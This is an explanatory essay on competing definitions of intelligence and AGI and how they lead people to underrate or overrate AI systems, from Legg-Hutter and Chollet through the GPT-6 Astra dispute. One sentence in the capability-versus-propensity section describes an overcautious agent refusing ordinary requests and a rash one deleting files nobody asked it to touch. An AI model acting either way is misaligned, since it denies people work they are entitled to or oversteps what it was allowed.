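# Definitions of Intelligence and the Misjudging of AI Capabilities

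## Intelligence, capability and the two ways to misjudge a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or proving a theorem. The field has never agreed on what intelligence is. Psychologists tend to look for measurable mental skills, computer scientists look for success at tasks, and philosophers ask how intelligence relates to consciousness, according to *Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in France. This disagreement matters in practice because people use the word to predict what a system will be able to do, and they buy, regulate or ignore systems based on those predictions. They can misjudge a system either by denying that it has an ability it does have or by crediting it with one it lacks.

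In a hypothetical case, a housing cooperative gives an AI system its accounts for the past year. Within ten minutes the system matches 1,900 payments to their invoices and finds a bill for £4,310 that the cooperative paid twice. The treasurer and the auditor both check the result and agree it is right. The treasurer defines intelligence as doing hard mental work well, so he or she calls the system intelligent and proposes letting it draw up next year's budget. The auditor defines intelligence as the ability to cope with the unfamiliar. The system must have been trained on thousands of similar ledgers, so the auditor calls the result clever copying and expects the system to fail on the cooperative's handwritten books from the 1990s. Each has used a definition of intelligence to predict how the system will do on a job that nobody has yet tried, and either prediction may be wrong.

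Something similar happened when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated, on the Munk Debates podcast, whether the quest for "true AI" is an existential risk. According to the commentary *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell held that a machine which burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple request would lack common sense, and that it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as easily as good ones. The commentary concludes that Russell used "intelligence" to mean flexible influence over the future, that Mitchell used it to mean something close to helpfulness, and that they had no real disagreement about dangerous machines. That conclusion is probably too generous, because agreeing on a definition would not settle whether a machine with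 great power to reach goals would also understand what people meant by an instruction and act on it.

### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers set its numerical weights by training it on a vast body of text, then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. To produce a reply, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent is a system that works in this way over many turns to complete a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such systems calling tools, modifying the state of whatever they work on and adapting to intermediate results. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It controls which text reaches the model, which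 tools the model can use and what carries over between steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Engineers also call the software that runs a benchmark a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the two by timing, since an agent's harness steers the work while it goes on and an evaluation harness scores it afterwards.

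People use "the AI" to mean either a bare model or a whole agent, which can lead them to misjudge what AI can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites a language model with access to public genetics databases that scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who had tested only bare models would have judged those models correctly but badly underestimated what a laboratory could have been running.

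### Which word a claim needs

Capability here means what a system would reliably succeed at if someone gave it the task under stated conditions. Intelligence is a looser term that, depending on the speaker, covers how many capabilities a system has, how it acquired them, or how closely it resembles a person. Consciousness means having any experience at all. Understanding is harder to classify, partly because people use the word for both a kind of competence and a kind of experience.

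The textbook chapter *Intelligence* argues that a system that can plan, manipulate or deceive is dangerous whether those abilities come from "real understanding" or sophisticated pattern matching, and whether or not the system is conscious. That seems right, but capability is only part of a claim about risk, just as a locksmith's ability to burgle houses doesn't mean he will. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates capability from propensity, meaning what a system tends to do. More capability consistently improves results, while a propensity can do damage by being either too strong or too weak. For example, an overcautious agent refuses ordinary requests, and a rash one deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. A forecast of harm therefore requires a capability, some reason to think that the system or its user will use it, and enough access to do the damage. Consciousness bears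 on the separate question of whether people could wrong the system.

Understanding matters for a different reason. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes it as having a mental model of a subject, an internal representation whose structure resembles the subject's own, and argues that such a model grounds competence beyond the cases someone learned from. On this account, people ask whether a bookkeeper understands accounts because they cannot test the bookkeeper on every future ledger. The auditor's worry about the handwritten books is of this kind, and it is reasonable. Understanding is still a proxy, though. If the auditor can get thirty of the old books and run the system on them, the results are more direct evidence for the forecast than any theory of understanding.

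A claim that a system is useful is a claim about what people can do with it. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, physicians with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial using the same cases, the physician and the model assessed each case separately, and the physician then received an AI-written synthesis of the two assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. Readers would have underrated the model if they had judged it by the physicians' 2-point gain, and expected too much of the product if they had assumed the model's 16-point lead would carry over to clinics.

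### What it takes to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) argue that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They reach this definition by ruling out simpler ones.

To have an ability, a model must succeed reliably over a range of instances. A program that ignores its input and prints random words will occasionally print the right answer to any question, but it has hardly any abilities. A model can also have an ability and still fail a given test, just as a person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability in a badly lit room. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability competence and its display on a particular occasion performance. A language model's performance varies with the wording of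 the request and the way the software picks tokens, which often have little to do with the ability in question.

Under a looser rule, a model can do X if it reliably gets X right under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most people who build and test models use this rule, but they also object to it, because a system can be right by coincidence. If a model is told to answer 57 whatever comes next and is then asked for 23 plus 34, its answer will be correct but won't show whether it can add. They therefore add the condition about trying, which they define without assuming that a model has a will. A model tries to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, and one can test this by changing the question. A model that is adding will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. The model told to answer 57 will still answer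 57 when the numbers change, so addition doesn't explain its output.

A model has a capability if there is at least one set of conditions under which all its attempts at the task succeed, across many instances. An output counts as an attempt if that is the best explanation for it.

Harding and Sharadin name several weaknesses in their account. Altering the question works badly for translation, where almost any change to the input changes the task. It also cannot separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in every circumstance. Training might also stop a model from ever attempting hate speech, whatever the prompt. Most people would then say the model had lost the ability, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. They mention a possible fix, which is to count only attempts that the model has some real chance of making.

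They also leave open how reliable is reliable enough, rightly, because that depends on the stakes. A single success at producing hate speech, in any situation, may be cause for concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how language models learn to reason, makes the threshold explicit. Let P(q) be the probability that a model solves task q within a fixed computing budget. The task is within the model's capability if P(q) reaches δ, a number between 0 and 1 that marks reliable success and excludes lucky guesses. The choice of δ matters a great deal. A system that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. That system is nearly as good as one that solves the problem outright if a computer can check every answer, as it can with a formal proof, but it is close to worthless if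 nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Underrating and overattribution

A claim about capability should specify the system, the task, the conditions and the success rate. "AI can do accounts" leaves most of these out. A testable claim would be "This agent, with access to the bank records and no human help, reconciles a small cooperative's yearly ledger without error at least nineteen times in twenty."

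Underrating a system means concluding that it lacks a capability it has, while overattribution means concluding that it has a capability it lacks, or that one ability brings others with it. Suppose the cooperative in the invented case tries the system on both jobs. The system reconciles 28 of 30 handwritten books, but the board could use only 4 of the 20 budgets it drafts. The auditor has underrated the system, and the treasurer has overattributed capability to it. A person who held both opinions would have made both errors about the same system.

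Mitchell gives a real example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Mitchell's group tested three leading models of the time on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from small coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. When the models received the grids as text, with numbers for colours, about 30% of their correct answers came with a stated rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea. People who got the answer right stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. When the models received the grids as images, they did badly, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then got something like the dimensions of the grid wrong. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would therefore overestimate the models' abstract reasoning in text and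 underestimate it in images. This evidence is only suggestive, because a stated rule is a rough guide to how a model reached its answer, as Mitchell grants, and a rule the puzzle's designer never intended may still fit the examples.

Van Duijn and colleagues connect the two errors with two habits of mind. Anthropomorphism is reading human traits into a system because it behaves somewhat like a person, and anthropocentric bias is denying a system an ability because it fails, or succeeds, in ways that people do not. These pairings don't always hold, because anthropomorphism can also lead an observer to underrate a machine. Among people, anyone who can do advanced algebra can count the letters in a word. An observer who expects the same of a machine, and sees it miscount letters, may decide that it cannot do algebra either.

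The distinction between competence and performance guards against hasty verdicts, but people can abuse it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability that one otherwise has good grounds to ascribe. That is reasonable, but an enthusiast could use the same argument to excuse every failure. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, to say that a system can do something is to say that suitable conditions exist. One well-run demonstration, with many instances and a check for coincidence, is strong evidence that they do, but no finite run of failures quite proves that they don't. The doubter is therefore entitled to ask the enthusiast to name the conditions and test them. If a serious search finds none, it is more likely that the system cannot do the task.

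### How a definition leads to an error

A definition of intelligence leads people to misjudge a system when they use it in place of evidence about the task. Using the word in an unusual sense is not enough to cause this, since the auditor could call the system unintelligent and still predict its results correctly on every ledger. People substitute definitions for evidence in three main ways.

The most obvious way a definition of intelligence can lead people to misjudge a machine is by setting the bar too high or too low. If intelligence requires consciousness, a system won't count as intelligent however well it reconciles accounts, whereas a fluent chatbot will count at once if the only requirement is conversation that passes for human. People then treat the label as evidence of what the system can do, so they assume that a system called "not really intelligent" can't handle the old books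 and that an "intelligent" one is ready for the budget. Lin sees the first mistake in the AI policies of two scientific publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which stated in April 2026 that such systems cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin would rather ask which tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system performs them, since an editor could act on the answers.

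A definition of intelligence can also lead people to infer one ability from another. The treasurer reasoned that good bookkeeping shows intelligence and that a budget takes intelligence. Such inferences often work with people, which is why employers look at exam results. Mitchell warns that exams made for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI systems, which can memorise far more than a person and exploit accidental patterns in the questions. People can also infer one failure from another, as happened with the letters and the algebra. Mitchell's position in the debate with Russell seems open to the same objection. If being "intelligent" includes having common sense about instructions, then a vastly powerful machine without that common sense looks like a contradiction in terms. But if machines can have one ability without the other, such a machine could exist and would be dangerous.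 How likely that is needs to be investigated.

The remaining source of misjudgment is the test. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so researchers who adopt a definition have to pick a task to stand in for it. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Mitchell retells two old cases in which tests failed in opposite directions. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and a study in 1904 judged the ability genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that the horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. It had been stopping when it saw a small change in the questioner's expression. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, took searching for a hidden toy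 as the sign that an infant knows hidden things still exist. He concluded that babies lack this knowledge before about nine months. Many later researchers argue that babies have it much earlier and fail to search because they forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements.

AI benchmarks stand in for abilities, as hoof taps did for arithmetic and reaching did for a belief about objects. Many abilities, as Harding and Sharadin point out, have no benchmark, and some, such as original scientific discovery, may never have a good one. When a good benchmark is missing, people judge the ability by how the system does on something else, and what they accept as a fair substitute depends a good deal on what they think intelligence is.

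## Definitions of intelligence applied to the same systems

The treasurer and the auditor in the invented case each used a rough definition of intelligence. Researchers and companies have written far more exact ones, but people who apply them to the same system still reach opposite verdicts. Most of the argument now concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine whose abilities are broad rather than confined to one job. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Mitchell recalls that the term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt that projects such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field. They wanted to return to building broadly capable, humanlike machines, but they never settled how to recognise one.

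Five kinds of definition matter most today. They define intelligence or AGI by success across all possible environments, efficiency in learning, scores on tests of human mental abilities, breadth combined with skill level, or performance at paid work.

### Success in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn that sentence into a formula. An environment is anything that an agent can act on and that returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The intelligence Υ of an agent π is

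Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth.

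Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests reward the same preference. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Deep Blue scores very low under the formula because it wins at one complicated game and fails at everything else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can use.

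However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so changing the language can reverse a ranking. Suppose there were only two environments, a game of sums and a maze. Agent A scores 0.9 at sums and 0.2 in the maze, while agent B scores 0.3 at sums and 0.8 in the maze. In a language with built-in commands for arithmetic, the sums take 2 bits to describe and the maze takes 4. In a language with built-in commands for drawing grids, the sums take 4 bits and the maze takes 2.

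| Description language | Weight of sums | Weight of maze | Score of agent A | Score of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic commands | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.238 | 0.125 |
| Grid commands | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.106 | 0.219 |

Agent A is nearly twice as intelligent as agent B in one language and about half as intelligent in the other, although neither agent has changed. Program lengths in the two languages can differ only by a limited amount, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one run in the other. But a difference of 2 bits was enough here to multiply a weight by four. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change in this way, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the language is simple.

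Hutter later helped show how large this effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score in the language it was designed for. They rig the language so that a single environment takes nearly all the weight. In that environment, AIXI's first move brings zero reward forever and any other first move brings full reward forever, so AIXI scores close to zero. With a similar trick, they bring an agent that does nothing very close to the top score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also call the rigged languages unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test for naturalness. One could require a short translator to some standard language, but someone would have to choose the standard.

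A practical person could ignore the rigged languages because they are so contrived. The toy case is more worrying because a language with arithmetic commands and one with grid commands both look reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the weights. It supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting.

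Anyone who used the formula to judge ordinary work would tend to underrate AI systems. Bookkeeping, law and medicine take a great many bits to describe, so skill at them would add little to the total. The formula may underrate people too. Legg and Hutter point out that the human brain is specialised for human senses, and wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. Nobody can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says that building a usable test from the definition is not straightforward. Most people therefore quote the sentence and leave out the formula. Using the sentence alone risks the opposite error, overattribution, because whoever uses it can choose which environments make up the "wide range".

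### Efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it as high as they like on any given task by building in knowledge or adding practice. Under his definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

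Chollet again uses program lengths to define these quantities exactly. S is the shortest program that does a task well enough, H(S) is its length, and H(S|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X.

- Priors are the share of S that the system contains at the start: [H(S) − H(S|starting system)] / H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that practice leaves out: H(S|T) / H(S), where T is the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice cases.
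- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of practice, added up and divided by H(S).

For example, suppose the shortest adequate program for reading the cooperative's handwritten books is 1,000 bits long. If 200 more bits would turn the system as delivered into that program, the system's priors are 0.8. If the shortest program that can read every practice book needs 600 more bits to read the rest, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. A system deserves more credit for a given level of skill when the generalisation difficulty is high and its priors and experience are low.

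Generalisation difficulty can be high even when the training examples look easy. Chollet imagines a program that has to label points on a line and is given two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

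Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about two things that matter a good deal for language models. Legg and Hutter want one scale for all possible agents. Chollet replies that intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, and that the range people care about is the only one anyone can assess at present. They also treat built-in knowledge differently. The Legg-Hutter formula rewards an agent for learning fast but does not lower its score for knowledge its builders put in. A model that has absorbed much of what people have written would get full credit under that formula, whereas Chollet would lower its score for having absorbed that text.

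Chollet's definition suits the auditor, who wanted to know about unfamiliar books. It tends to underrate systems on familiar work, since a system trained on a million ledgers may learn inefficiently and still do the accounts perfectly well. A high score can also lead people to overrate a system if they take quick learning of new puzzles as proof of ability at everything else. Chollet does not present the definition as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it, which seems right.

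### A battery of human abilities

Psychologists normally measure human intelligence with a battery, a set of tests of separate mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machines. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together.

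The battery covers ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. Within a domain, graders divide the points among narrower abilities and award them according to which tasks the system can do. In hearing, for instance, speech recognition is worth 4 points and the quality of the system's voice is worth 3. Telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm and judging music are worth 1 point each. OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 got 4 points for speech recognition, 2 for its voice and none for the other three, for a total of 6.

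| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but scores across abilities remained very uneven. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new memories, which includes recalling the next day what a user said.

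This battery is more likely to underrate a system than to overrate it. Full marks in mathematics require only skills from arithmetic up to calculus, so a system that settles a famous open problem gets the same 10 points as one that passes a calculus exam. Hendrycks and colleagues also object when a model without long-term memory compensates by keeping notes in a very long prompt or looking things up in a database. They call this a "capability contortion" that gives an illusion of generality. The objection is fair for work that goes on for weeks, because the notes eventually outgrow the prompt. But a firm that buys an agent also gets its harness, and if the agent reliably finishes the job using its notes, then on Harding and Sharadin's account it can do the job.

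The battery shares the weakness that Mitchell saw in exams made for people, so it can also lead people to credit a machine with abilities it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to reword the questions in case the machine was trained on them, and they treat success on any one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient.

### How the rule for combining scores changes the result

The totals in the table also depend on how the domain scores are combined. Adding them lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. If one system scores 50% in all ten domains and another scores 100% in five and 0% in the other five, the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 50% for both. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 50% for the first system and 0% for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero. If the second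 system's five weak scores were 1% instead of 0%, its geometric mean would be 10%.

Neither mean is correct for every purpose. An office that can give the uneven system only the kinds of work it does perfectly would much prefer it to a system that is mediocre at everything. But the uneven system is useless for a job that needs all ten abilities at once.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes the view that a system is only general if it is reasonably good in every domain. Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary average of n domain scores s with a family of averages:

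AGI(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati calculates the result for values of p between −1 and 1 and averages them. On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table.)

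The whole drop in GPT-5's score comes from the rule for combining the test results, since it performed no worse on any test. The score also depends on how zeros are handled. These formulas don't work properly with zeros, so Fourati replaces each one with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% rather than 0%. With one zero among ten domains, a replacement number a thousand times smaller would cut the 16% in half.

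The stricter averages are also very sensitive to the weakest domain. If GPT-5 improved from 0% to 30% at storing long-term memories and stayed the same at everything else, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%. Fourati tests the same improvement and also finds a large gain. Someone tracking progress by the geometric mean would see no change for years and then a large jump, even though the system had gained only one ability.

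Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, and an easier set of puzzles would have made the ordinary average look like the better match.

Readers can overrate a system when they take a middling ordinary average to mean middling ability at everything. They can underrate it when they take a low total on Fourati's measure to mean that it is weak at the things it does best. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with 90% overall on their own measure and 0% for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score. That is good advice, because a reader with all ten numbers can apply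 whichever rule suits the job.

### Performance levels and economic work

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates systems on breadth and performance instead of giving them a single score. Breadth is either narrow or general, and performance has six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar systems of the time as "emerging AGI", meaning they equalled or somewhat outperformed an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

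The grid is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but Scientific American reports that the proposal does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison. The lowest AGI level, "emerging AGI", tends to make people overestimate a system, since they may remember only "AGI". The higher levels can lead people to underestimate a system that is brilliant in some fields but poor in many others, because it will not reach a high general level.

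OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of covering something that affects people's lives, but it is very hard to test. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and Aguilera Briones (2026) adds in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the charter also doesn't specify quality, supervision, cost or time. OpenAI has a benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but reported no result on it for its model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

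The charter's definition tends to make people underrate AI systems, because a system could fall well short of its high bar and still be extraordinary or dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or run sophisticated attacks on power grids. Replacing the charter's test with a simpler economic one, such as revenue, is more likely to make people overrate systems. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology can also earn money on that scale, as the iPhone has.

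### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He singled out the model's ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

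AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. The society, a research organisation, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It found evidence of ability in several areas that people have treated as parts of general intelligence, with large differences between them. Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed measures. The society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. It concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

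The AGI Society also warned against giving Astra credit for the work of other systems. In the same month, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Citing the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI would therefore give Astra too much credit. AI in September 2026 was also more advanced than Astra alone would suggest.

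The researchers who commented on the claim mostly disagreed about the standard, not about what Astra had done. Musser (2026) collected several of their views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models. He separates generality from skill, much as the DeepMind grid does, and argues that a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of requests. That is a reasonable meaning for "general", but it leads to overattribution if a listener assumes that a system that can attempt anything will usually succeed.

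Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, applies a standard closer to Chollet's. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. People would not meet this standard either. Bach also objects to the enormous computing power that today's models use. Legg and Hutter had already argued against building limits on resources into the definition. If a rat could solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Anyone who applies Bach's standard is bound to underrate a system that needs a lot of resources to get good results.

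Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the idea of AGI, used Astra and found that it did only what he could have done himself, but faster. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. He was comparing Astra with a leading AI researcher, which is a much higher bar than the well-educated adult used by Hendrycks and colleagues. A machine that does what an expert can do, but faster, might even come close to meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter.

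Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang by pointing to a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would accept success at eight of its ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality. Marcus is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but the two standards treat weaknesses differently. A system could fail two of the ten tasks completely and still pass, whereas it needs full marks in every domain to score 100% on the battery. An advantage of the task list is its pass mark, which its designers set before anyone claimed success.

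Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, applied the most demanding standard. He told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. This standard amounts to Fourati's formula with p at minus infinity, where the overall score equals the score for the weakest ability. Walsh may well be right about the eight-year-old, but an employer would learn very little from such a failure about whether Astra can handle the spreadsheets.

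Aguilera Briones had found the same pattern a few months earlier, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under a definition based purely on performance, which lets the person making the claim choose the tasks. It failed under the DeepMind levels, the battery of human abilities and Chollet's definition. It could not be decided under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the disagreement than as a measure of it.

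### Hidden values and the cost of vagueness

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are among those who argue that definitions of AGI carry hidden values. Whoever writes a definition decides which abilities count and how much, then presents the result as a fact about machines. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney made this criticism of the definition in OpenAI's charter. Johnson said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition puts productivity ahead of care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. Aguilera Briones adds that whoever writes a definition may have a stake in whether a system meets it. That is a reason to want someone else to certify the result, though it does not make the definition wrong.

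The criticism applies to researchers' definitions as well as the companies'. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing the same weight as reasoning, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Chollet's definition includes an explicit "value function" for how much each task matters, which he calls subjective. Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the virtues of their formula, but someone still has to choose the programming language that determines the weights. These value judgements do little harm when readers can see and change them, as they can with the ten domain scores, but they do more harm in a phrase like "smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools.

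Johnson concluded that Astra was not AGI, because no stable definition exists to judge it by. That reasoning supports a weaker conclusion, that neither the claim that Astra is AGI nor its denial has a settled meaning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to saying so when he called AGI a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term".

A vague definition of general intelligence matters more as systems get closer to meeting it. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made this point in June 2026 by comparing it to driving toward an imprecise destination. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London can do without a street address for most of the day, but will need one on reaching the city. Deep Blue in 1997 was so far from general intelligence that no sensible definition would have counted it, so nobody had to choose between definitions. Astra is close enough that whether it counts depends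 on the definition used.

The best definition also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones distinguishes a definition meant to settle public claims, which has to resist false alarms, from one meant to trigger precautions, which should tolerate some false alarms to allow early action. A safety team and a company's investors could therefore look at the same results for Astra, disagree about whether it is AGI, and both be using the word sensibly.

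## Arguments from how a system works, and evidence from inside it

The auditor in the invented case accepted that the system had matched the payments correctly, but guessed that it had done so by "clever copying". People reason the same way when they grant that GPT-6 Astra can fill in a spreadsheet but say it isn't intelligent because it only predicts the next token. Whether they are right depends partly on an old philosophical question, which is whether the right behaviour is enough for intelligence or the right process must produce it. It also depends on what the process is, and researchers can now observe some of that directly.

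### Turing's case for a test by conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought that answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

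Turing argues for testing a machine through typed conversation because questions can introduce almost any subject and the machine isn't penalised for how it looks. He points out that nobody can feel another person's thoughts, so people already rely on what others say and do, and politely assume that everyone thinks. Examiners rely on the same evidence in an oral exam to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines a machine that has written a sonnet and can defend its choice of words under such questioning. He argues that anyone who would accept those answers as evidence of a student's understanding should also accept them from the machine.

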